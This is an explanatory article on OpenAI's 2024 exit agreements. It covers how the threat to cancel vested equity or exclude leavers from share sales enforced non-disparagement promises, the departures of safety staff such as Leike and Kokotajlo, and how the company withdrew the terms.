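# OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements: employee equity, non-disparagement and safety staff's freedom to speak

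## Employee equity, exit contracts and the departures of May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, stood to lose equity they had already earned, in many cases worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper revealed the practice on May 17 in a Vox story, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for it the next day.

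OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. The company has warned that even more capable systems could lead to human extinction. Outsiders rely heavily on former employees to learn how carefully OpenAI is proceeding. The contract bound those former employees, and it had force because of the way OpenAI had paid them.

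### Pay, vesting and the sale of equity

Startups commonly pay staff partly in salary and partly in equity, a stake in the company. According to Business Insider, employees accept a relatively low starting salary for the chance that their stake will be worth millions years later. The equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages as the employee works through a schedule set in the contract. If a company grants an engineer 1,000 units that vest in equal yearly parts over four years, and she leaves after two, she would normally keep the 500 vested units and lose her claim to the rest.

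The vested 500 are different because they are pay for work she has already done. Vox reported in a second story on May 22 that OpenAI's staff tended to think of vested equity like salary already in the bank. When a company cancels vested equity or takes it back, this is called a clawback.

According to Vox, equity often made up most of what an OpenAI employee expected to earn. In 2024 OpenAI was a for-profit company with a cap on its investors' returns, ultimately controlled by a nonprofit. Instead of ordinary shares, it gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), each a claim on a portion of the company's future profits. PPUs paid nothing until there were profits to share, so a holder who wanted money sooner had to sell them.

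Because OpenAI was private, its employees could not sell their equity on the stock market, as employees of a publicly traded company such as Google can. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which a company lets staff and former staff sell equity to investors. The company chooses the date and how much each person may sell, and it may also choose who takes part. OpenAI closely guarded the details of its tender offers. In February 2024, it closed the last one before the affair. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was due to lead that sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). OpenAI had planned the sale for 2023 and then delayed it, so even staff in good standing could not count on a date. Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity* that people in this position may also owe tax on their equity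 before they can sell any of it.

A private company can therefore deprive a former employee of the value of vested equity either by cancelling the units or by leaving them in the person's name and excluding the person from every sale. OpenAI threatened both in its exit paperwork.

### What a leaver may have to sign

Much of the press and social media coverage called the OpenAI document "the NDA", a label that covered three different promises, only some of which are unusual.

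A general release is a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, for example over a disputed bonus or an unfair dismissal. Employers routinely ask for releases. A release ordinarily leaves the person free to talk, so few OpenAI employees worried about a line in their joining papers that required one. OpenAI's document, which it called a general release, also contained the other two promises.

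A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep certain information secret, such as a model's design or plans for an unreleased product. Piper noted that these agreements are common in Silicon Valley. People worried about AI risk have their own reason to want them, since a company that leaks its methods gives those methods to less careful developers. A non-disclosure agreement can also cover its own existence, as OpenAI's did, so a former employee who merely acknowledged it was in breach. When a former employee said nothing about OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether that person was content, discreet or under contract.

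A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize the company, whether or not the criticism reveals anything secret. A person bound by one could break it by telling a friend that the company's latest published paper was poor. Defamation law already gives a company a remedy against false and damaging statements, so the agreement adds protection from true statements and honest opinions. Former staff can still praise the company, so the public hears a biased sample of what they think. Some agreements are mutual, meaning the company also promises not to criticize the employee.

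Non-disparagement agreements are not rare. Some employers put one in the offer letter, where a candidate can weigh it before taking the job. Others attach one to severance, which is money the company did not already owe, offered at departure and usually in return for signing a release. An employee with $2 million in vested equity who turns down $50,000 of severance to speak freely keeps the $2 million and gives up a known and fairly modest sum.

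OpenAI, by contrast, gave nothing in return for the signature except equity that the employee had already vested, Vox found. In the example, an employee who keeps the right to speak freely now gives up as much as $2 million instead of $50,000, and the company puts up no money of its own. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". That threat set OpenAI's terms apart, since most of the individual promises were of familiar kinds.

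### The departures that drew attention to the silence

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The next day two of its best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. He and Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. As a board member, Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to dismiss Altman. After the staff rebelled, he said he regretted it, and he had not come back to work since Altman's return.

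In a warm farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Leike said only that he had resigned. For several days, people speculated about whether the company had forced the two men out or whether they had seen something alarming. Other safety staff had left in the preceding months with just as little explanation. William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher who resigned in February, answered "no comment" when asked why.

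Leike spoke out on Friday, May 17, the day of Piper's story. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. Instead, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and his team had at times struggled to get the computing power it needed. News also came that day that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research (Fortune, 2024). The company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people.

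Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, looked into the complaint about computing power. When OpenAI announced the team, it publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. They said it drew a far smaller amount from the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the sources said it could not pursue its more ambitious ideas.

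The wording of the promise makes a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The percentage applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6% of the total three years later. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team after ten months, though closing the team made it hard to see how OpenAI would ever keep it.

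Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but five of them supported what Leike had said under his own name. Those five thought the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman. A sixth disagreed only about the timing, saying the shortage had been there from the start. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X that they were grateful for his work and that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They stressed rigorous testing and did not address the 20%.

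It is hard to say how much the contracts explain any one person's silence. Leike spoke within three days, and Sutskever had a new project and perhaps no wish to quarrel. The better evidence comes from the people who talked to Kahn, who asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both.

The departures continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned in April and refused to sign the exit agreement. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he estimated that of about 30 people who had been working on the long-term risks of AGI, about 16 remained in August. Those who had left by then included the co-founder John Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo did not think that they had acted together, and described "people sort of individually giving up". He also said that there was a chilling effect on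 staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish.

This count comes from one man, who was by then a public critic of the company. He could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, and he acknowledged that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could do similar work. It is also unclear how exceptional the loss was without a figure for turnover among OpenAI's other researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Several prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, thought concern about AGI risk was overblown and would have seen little to regret in the departures.

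Later reorganizations fit Kokotajlo's account better than OpenAI's. In October 2024 the company broke up its AGI readiness team as its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage left on good terms, but he wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. OpenAI has since also disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams.

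### OpenAI equity after 2024

OpenAI has since changed its legal form. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI's reply to a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit still controls it, and in January 2026 OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion.

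Staff sales have also become much larger. In October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026), whose headline gives a later valuation, reports that more than 600 people took part and that 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. On these figures the average seller received almost $11 million. OpenAI had been willing to let staff sell $10.3 billion, and Fortune (2025) suggested that many held on because they expected the price to rise. Companies arrange such sales largely to keep staff, who have less reason to accept a rival's offer if they can sell some of their equity.

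By June 2026 OpenAI had held at least eight share sales in five years and its employees had received more than $9 billion, according to figures from The Information that Wilson cites. Another sale followed in August, of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI bought these shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

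The company's valuation thus rose about tenfold between the tender offers of February 2024 and August 2026. The value of each unit rose by less, because new investors took stakes in the company during that time, but anyone who gave up vested equity in the spring of 2024 still lost far more than it was worth at the time. OpenAI filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 and was still deciding in August whether to go ahead. Once a company is listed, its former employees can sell their shares on an exchange, usually after a waiting period of some months, and no longer need the company to invite them to sell.

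## How the exit documents put earned equity at risk

When OpenAI employees joined the company and signed for their units, they agreed to sign a release if they later left. The requirement appeared in a paragraph headed "Release of Claims", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI* from a thread by Piper. It gave departing employees 60 days to sign and deliver a general release of claims against the partnership that issued the units. If an employee missed the deadline, the partnership would cancel all her units. A separate clause already returned unvested units to OpenAI when anyone left, so the release requirement put vested units at risk.

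The paragraph did not mention criticism of the company. The release it described covered "all matters relating to the Partnership" up to the day of departure, so even a careful reader could have expected only an ordinary waiver.

### The release and its deadline

Employees received the release when they quit. It contained a waiver of claims, but Piper found that it also contained the lifelong non-disparagement agreement. It required employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and to keep the whole agreement secret. It also included a non-solicitation clause, which usually bars a person from luring away staff or customers, and a broad non-interference clause, which usually bars a person from disrupting the company's business relationships.

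Some people signed without knowing that they were promising not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who refused to sign, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that several of his friends had signed on their last day without reading all of the paperwork. As he remembered it, the warning about equity came near the top and the promise came a couple of pages later.

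A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, called consideration. OpenAI's stated consideration was that the employee would keep her vested units. Since she had already earned them, thezvi, who is not a lawyer, thought a court might well find that OpenAI had given nothing and refuse to enforce the agreement. OpenAI could have replied that the units had depended on a release from the start. But the joining papers had asked only for a release of claims, so a departing employee might have had her own lawyer draft a waiver that released her claims and did nothing else, then argued that it met the condition. Her success would have depended on how the partnership agreement defined a general release, and she could have lost her units if the argument failed.

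She also had little time to find that lawyer. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. A second asked for two more weeks. The representative warned that a refusal to sign "could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

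Piper put that last claim to four experts in employment and labor law, including Benton-Hayes, who thought the threat was far from standard. Piper also looked for other companies that did the same, and the only major one she found was TikTok, though Skype had once faced complaints over something similar.

### Three powers over vested units

OpenAI managed staff equity through a holding company, and Vox obtained that company's incorporation documents. Those documents gave OpenAI three powers over units an employee had already earned.

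One provision let OpenAI cancel the units (PPUs) of anyone who did not sign a general release within 60 days. thezvi rejected the possible defense that PPUs are shares in a partnership's profits, which a partner can fairly lose on leaving. His reason was that Altman had described the units as vested equity.

OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". This power mattered most to current employees. An employee who annoys her managers ordinarily risks her job and her unvested equity, but at OpenAI she also risked several years of past pay. Signing the exit papers would not necessarily have protected that pay.

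OpenAI also had absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. An excluded person would keep her units, but could get money for them only if OpenAI paid out profits, listed on a stock exchange or changed its mind. OpenAI could therefore exclude people from sales and still truthfully state that it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

OpenAI can also exclude former employees from sales of its equity for as long as they hold units. Once an employee has signed the release, OpenAI can no longer cancel her units for failing to sign, but she still needs a new invitation to each sale. CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI had told staff it would try to hold a tender offer about once a year. A former employee with a large holding could therefore spend years avoiding anything that might displease the company, regardless of what she had signed.

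OpenAI turned to its power to exclude people from share sales when one former employee challenged the threat of cancellation, declining to sign the first agreement and hiring a lawyer. According to Vox, the company then sent new documents that dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that a person who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". It is not clear who authorized the change. The new threat was harder to fight, because cancelling earned pay gives an employee an obvious loss to take to court, whereas exclusion from an optional sale looks like a use of discretion the employee had agreed to.

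When Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded people in this way or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That might reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but it doesn't make clear what would happen to someone who had refused to sign. OpenAI let some former staff sell in its next large tender offer, in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, was buying at $210 a share from people who had received their equity more than two years earlier. By then, because of the scandal, shutting out critics would have done OpenAI much more harm than before.

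### An invented example

As an example with invented figures, suppose an engineer leaves with vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender price. For simplicity, assume she can sell them all at that price if she signs, and ignore tax. If she refuses and OpenAI excludes her from its sales, suppose she has a 25% chance of ever selling at that price, perhaps because the company goes public or relents.

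| What happens | Value on paper | Expected proceeds | Free to criticize OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs | $2 million | $2 million | No |
| She refuses and OpenAI cancels her units | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| She refuses and OpenAI excludes her from sales | $2 million | $500,000 | Yes |

The expected proceeds in the last row are 25% of $2 million, or $500,000. Signing therefore leaves her $1.5 million better off in expectation, even though OpenAI would take none of her units if she refused. If OpenAI cancelled the units instead, the difference would be the full $2 million. In general, if her units are worth V and an excluded person has a probability p of selling them, keeping the right to speak costs her V × (1 − p) in expected proceeds. This cost rises with the company's value, so it is highest for people who joined early, who have probably also seen the most.

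If she thinks OpenAI may be bluffing and sees only an even chance that the company will exclude her, refusing is worth $1.25 million on average, and the cost of speaking falls to $750,000.

She might also sign and criticize the company anyway. Kokotajlo told Patel that one of the most powerful arguments he had to contend with was that OpenAI would never dare to sue a critic or take her equity, so a departing employee might as well sign and write the blog post later. If our engineer puts the risk of losing her units this way at 10%, signing and speaking has an expected value of $1.8 million, more than an honest refusal. Kokotajlo suspected that many people had accepted this argument. Having signed may also explain why so few of them then spoke, since a person who has signed takes the risk again with every criticism, and a lawsuit could cost her more than the units.

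Many of the former employees Piper interviewed feared Altman himself, as well as what he might do to their equity.

A person close to OpenAI told Piper that they did not know of anyone before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled a former employee's vested equity may well have been accurate, but if nobody had refused, the company had never needed to carry out its threat to do so.

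### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, where much of his work was forecasting. He wrote scenarios of the next few years of AI that circulated inside the company. In The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that OpenAI did not want him to publish them and that he left partly for the freedom to publish. His larger reason, which he gave at the time, was that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He said that when he joined, the colleagues he talked to generally assumed OpenAI would pause once its systems could automate AI research, but by the time he left he no longer believed it would.

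He received the exit papers after his goodbye party. He and his wife discussed them for a month or two and consulted lawyers. He thought it was "rich" for a nonprofit that existed to benefit humanity to ask for such a promise, and he refused to sign.

He was giving up a large sum to keep his ability to criticize the company in the future, an ability he might never use. He explained his reasons on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in a thread that the user simeon_c had started. He had no particular revelation in mind and was not yet sure what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a bit.

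He found the sum hard to estimate, but in the same thread he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth, at least. TIME later valued it at about $2 million. If both are right, the family had about $2.35 million and would have kept about $350,000. In the 2026 interview he remembered the share as 80%, which would have left them about $500,000. He has repeatedly said that they were not in need. He also told Patel that his forecasts had influenced the decision, since someone who expects superintelligence to transform the world by the end of the decade has less reason to save for later decades.

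By refusing to sign, he kept the right to call OpenAI reckless, criticize its published papers and tell people what the exit agreement said. But as he pointed out on LessWrong, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed when he was hired. He could not reveal the company's technical secrets, so an outsider who wanted to know what OpenAI was building would have learned little more from him than from a colleague who had signed the exit agreement.

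He eventually kept the equity. Piper had reported on May 17 that he had to surrender it, and he believed this too at the time. But other employees began asking the leadership about the clause, and the company backed down. "I got to keep the money," he said in the 2026 interview. The episode's description still says that he "walked away from $2 million", which is misleading because he decided to give up the money but didn't lose it.

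Patel suggested to Kokotajlo that the threat looked in retrospect like an obvious bluff, which OpenAI would have to abandon as soon as a journalist heard of it. Kokotajlo replied that he had not known this. He was unsure whether such agreements were standard practice, and he expected one small news story and some sympathy from people in AI safety. Most of all, he was afraid of accidentally breaking the law. His answer seems fair, because the bluff would be obvious only to someone who knew the law and could predict the public's reaction, and seven days was little time to learn about either.

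Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, seems to have faced a milder version of the choice. Kokotajlo told Patel, with some uncertainty, that Aschenbrenner had been there for less than a year and had no vested equity. OpenAI offered to let his equity vest if he signed, and he declined. That is closer to ordinary severance, because the company was offering him something he did not yet have. Kokotajlo assumed that this was why OpenAI had felt no need to reverse the outcome, and he believed that Aschenbrenner had lost the equity.

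### Was the freedom worth the money?

The LessWrong thread began before Piper's story, when few people outside OpenAI knew how the equity terms worked. One commenter assumed that Kokotajlo had given up unvested equity, as people who quit normally do, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

Another commenter asked whether the sacrifice had been worthwhile, assuming Kokotajlo would otherwise have used the money altruistically. This is a serious objection to refusing to sign. If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, $2 million would pay for ten years of their work. Kokotajlo had written earlier in the thread that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

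The main argument in Kokotajlo's favor was that signing might have limited the work he could do next. One participant held that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company, especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably be ruled out of leadership positions in AI safety, and above all from policy work. The participant thought that Kokotajlo had a good chance of holding such a position and that few people could do the work as well, and would have been very surprised if the money had been worth more than that opportunity.

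A second participant strongly disagreed about non-disclosure agreements. He had signed about three with OpenAI, one for a month's work and the others to attend an event and give a talk, and they did not stop him from discussing what he had learned elsewhere. He agreed that a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify someone from any role where others might take their silence about a company as approval. The first participant accepted that narrow agreements were fine, but added that in practice people who are unsure what they have signed tend to say nothing about the company.

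The point they agreed on is the strongest reason to think Kokotajlo chose well. Once others suspect that a policy adviser isn't allowed to criticize OpenAI, they have to discount her praise of it too, and her judgment of the company is of little use to anyone. She can't easily use the money to regain that credibility. The argument is much weaker for an engineer who expects to do technical work and has no plans to comment on AI companies. For her, donating part of the $2 million might well do more good.

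The outcome also favors him, since his refusal helped expose the terms, which helped others who had signed. But he did not foresee that, and it would be a mistake to tell the next person that they will lose nothing by refusing.

simeon_c wanted to make refusal cheaper. The proposal was that people who fund AI safety work should give Kokotajlo some money or public recognition, both as a reward and to encourage others to refuse. Full repayment might be too much to ask. In the invented example, a fund that promised the engineer $1 million would cut her expected loss from exclusion to $500,000. The drawback is that donors would be replacing pay that OpenAI had withheld, and the company could go on making the threat at no cost to itself.

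Another commenter therefore preferred to fund a lawsuit. The commenter thought that a court would probably not let OpenAI take vested equity from people who refused to sign, and that a single ruling would protect every former employee, including those who had never heard of a compensation fund. The participant who had defended Kokotajlo's choice came to think legal funding was a slightly better use of money, but that both were worth doing. A related suggestion, which thezvi quoted, was to guarantee the legal fees of former employees who broke their agreements. Someone objected that AI companies might respond by hiring fewer people who worried openly about AI risk.

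## How OpenAI withdrew the terms, and what critics found

OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity within a week of Piper's first story, before any court had ruled on it. Altman responded first, writing on X on May 18 that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. He added that his team had been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

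This offered little to the former employees who needed it. Those who had promised to keep the agreement secret would have had to raise it with the chief executive, whom many of them feared, and ask him to waive it as a favor.

### What Altman knew

Four days later Vox published company documents. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. The papers contained the powers to cancel vested units and to keep people out of share sales. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the letter that warned departing employees about their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret exit agreement. In a message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier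 and that he was to blame for the delay.

The signatures alone do not prove that Altman lied. Chief executives sign long documents that lawyers draft, and "this" in his apology might have meant the clause or the way his staff were using it. The incorporation papers made units depend on a general release, which need not contain a promise of silence. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge.

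The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the claim of ignorance highly implausible. He argued that a power to cancel earned pay is too unusual for a lawyer to add to a contract without telling the client. He also quoted a researcher who said Altman could not have believed that every departing employee had promised never to criticize OpenAI in exchange for nothing. The researcher's argument is good if Altman knew about the promises, but his apology left unclear whether he did.

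The evidence is stronger that OpenAI kept giving people the old exit documents after its executives certainly knew about the provision and had decided the documents were wrong. Kwon said they noticed the provision in about the third week of April, but Lightcap's signature is on old exit papers dated April 29. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also said it had noticed the problem in February, which would mean it kept using the terms for more than two months.

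Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was one of 12 former employees who later asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quoted his declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement". According to Futurism, Markov was describing a staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the signed papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a meeting on May 22, but does not give Altman's answers.

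Markov could therefore say what Altman had told the staff, but to show that it was false, he seems to have relied on the same signatures as everyone else. By then he worked at Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit succeeded. OpenAI did not comment directly on his statements about Altman.

The court never weighed Markov's account. The judge rejected the former employees' brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she then had to decide. The case went to trial in 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) covered Altman's testimony about his past dealings with Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued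 too late. The verdict did not depend on what Altman knew about the exit papers.

Altman had therefore formally approved the power over vested units 13 months before he said he had not known. It is unclear whether he had read the clause or who decided to use it to obtain promises of silence.

### The release of former staff

On May 22 and 23 OpenAI went much further than Altman's first offer. It promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not the holder had signed anything. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and wrote to former employees to release them from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

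Piper believed that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. These were some of the people whose criticism of OpenAI would have carried the most weight. If OpenAI had released them unilaterally, its own promise not to criticize them would still have applied, but it could have offered to cancel both promises.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, described his agreement on May 24 in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. He had signed it, and promised to keep it secret, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Hilton was generous to OpenAI on many other points, so his account is good evidence that the threat worked.

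The release emails varied. OpenAI told some people who had left before the equity terms existed that it did "not intend to enforce" their agreement. Others received a release from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation promises. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was in the second group. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, she wrote that her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so she was unsure what legal force an email from one side had. Mowshowitz had the same worry. He thought that only a new contract would bind OpenAI, and that a company that does not intend to enforce a promise can change its intentions. Someone who had relied on OpenAI's word might well be able to hold the company to it, but only by going to court.

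One former employee noticed that although the email freed him to criticize OpenAI, he apparently still could not reveal that the agreement had existed, so he could not announce his release. He asked the company for permission and received it. A less persistent person would have stayed silent, and outsiders would have assumed that he still could not criticize the company.

### Changes to the share sales

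The release did not affect OpenAI's power to decide who could sell equity. Piper wanted the company to commit to never excluding anyone from sales for refusing to sign or for criticizing it. Mowshowitz advised former employees to sell everything at the next opportunity.

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described how OpenAI had used this power. In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million, usually some months later. A former employee with $8 million of units would have needed four sales, at roughly one a year, while a current employee could have sold the same amount at once. People who had joined competitors could not take part in the tender offer and had to sell in separate deals with OpenAI or with investors it had approved. OpenAI said the law required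 it to give all participants the same information, which had included details of unannounced deals with Microsoft.

The company could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". This alarmed people who had filed tax forms valuing their units at $0 when they received them. The fear was probably exaggerated, since a claim on future profits can be worth nothing at first and a great deal years later. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

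In late May a former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and in what circumstances. He had received no reply by the time CNBC published its story on June 11. A spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". This was more reassuring than the company's earlier statement to Vox, which had mentioned only where people worked, but OpenAI still decided who was eligible.

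OpenAI changed the rules later that month. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), current and former employees would have the same sale limit, people at competitors could join the same sale, and OpenAI would not enforce the mandatory buyback. Current staff would still get priority if people wanted to sell more equity than investors had agreed to buy.

The tender offer of December 2024 appears to have followed these rules. Fortune reported that each participant could sell up to $10 million, and the former employees who might sell included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Former employees also took part in the sale of October 2025. The rules on donating equity to charity took longer to settle. OpenAI had told staff that it would probably open donation rounds only to current employees, and Barnes recalled that the company had not let her donate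 her equity or give it to a colleague. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reported that current and former staff could now donate.

Former employees are much safer than they were in May 2024. But the new policy, as CNBC described it, did not include the commitment Piper had asked for, and OpenAI can rewrite it. Markov seems to have found the remaining risk acceptable, since he still held his equity when he accused Altman of lying.

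### How many people were still silent?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 former employees might have signed non-disparagement agreements, but by the end of May 2024 it counted only five who had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. The post also named several former employees who now worked on AI policy or safety testing, including Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. There was no evidence that either was under such an agreement, and the post invited anyone who was free of one to say so.

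The idea came from the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If an order arrives, the company removes the statement, and the public can infer that it received one. In the LessWrong version, each person who reports being free to speak makes the silence of the others more suspicious.

This works only if a large share of the people who are free to speak say so. Suppose that 80 of 100 former employees are free and 20 are bound by a promise. If a tenth of the free ones say so, 92 people remain silent and 22% of them are bound, barely more than the 20% an outsider would have guessed at the start. If nine tenths say so, only 28 people remain silent and 71% of them are bound. With five announcements among 500 people, an outsider could infer almost nothing from any one person's silence.

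The figure of 500 was also a count of people who could have signed. The post originally named at least nine people in policy and testing jobs. Three replied that they had never signed, and Barnes said that OpenAI had recently released her.

Piper had better evidence about the releases. She wrote in the comments that about half a dozen people she had interviewed before the announcement had since told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others had told her the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but could get a release by asking. She expected that anyone OpenAI had left out would have contacted her anonymously. Hilton added that most people do not want to be publicly linked to a controversy, and that many had no wish to criticize their former employer.

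Some participants still found it strange that people in policy jobs had not cleared up the matter, since they had the most to gain from doing so. But Piper's explanation is more likely than a secret refusal to release them, which would have been hard to hide from her and of little use to OpenAI. Her explanation does not cover the mutual agreements, which OpenAI had openly said it would keep.

Mowshowitz argued that the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 might have lasted if former employees had been free to describe their experiences. This is speculative. Current employees, who had a share sale pending, forced Altman's return, and stories from former colleagues might not have changed their minds. Mowshowitz also suspected that the policy was less of a blunder than it looked, because a company with a reputation for revenge can often get its way without making a threat.

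### Can someone under such a promise oversee AI companies?

According to the post, anyone who signed was also forbidden to do anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. On that reading, a former employee could not help write a law requiring safety tests before a model's release, because the law might cost OpenAI money. Hilton objected that the non-interference clause was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. A defender of the post replied that "interference" in a contract usually means anything that disrupts or damages a business. A June 1 note on the post left open whether Hilton was right.

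His reading fits the wording better. The clause protected OpenAI's relationships with groups such as employees, suppliers and investors, and a law on testing would not directly interfere with those relationships. But the same provision banned derogatory statements made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee could probably have helped write the law without breaking her agreement, then broken it by explaining in public why OpenAI's models made the law necessary.

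Hilton doubted that the promise mattered much in most of these jobs. Government officials and safety testers usually avoid criticizing particular companies, so as not to seem partisan, and several of the jobs require people to give up their equity. He also thought OpenAI would have looked extremely bad if it had enforced one of the agreements, and that some people had never noticed the clause. But he accepted that the agreements did more damage when the signer was prominent.

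Barnes's account of her own case partly supports him. She did not recall fear of losing money ever affecting her decisions, and she had assumed the promise did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The promise probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted AI companies to see that she kept her agreements and to trust her with confidential information. She thought that other things, which OpenAI's release did not end, did more to discourage criticism: ordinary confidentiality, researchers' wish to be neutral experts, and the companies' informal power to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

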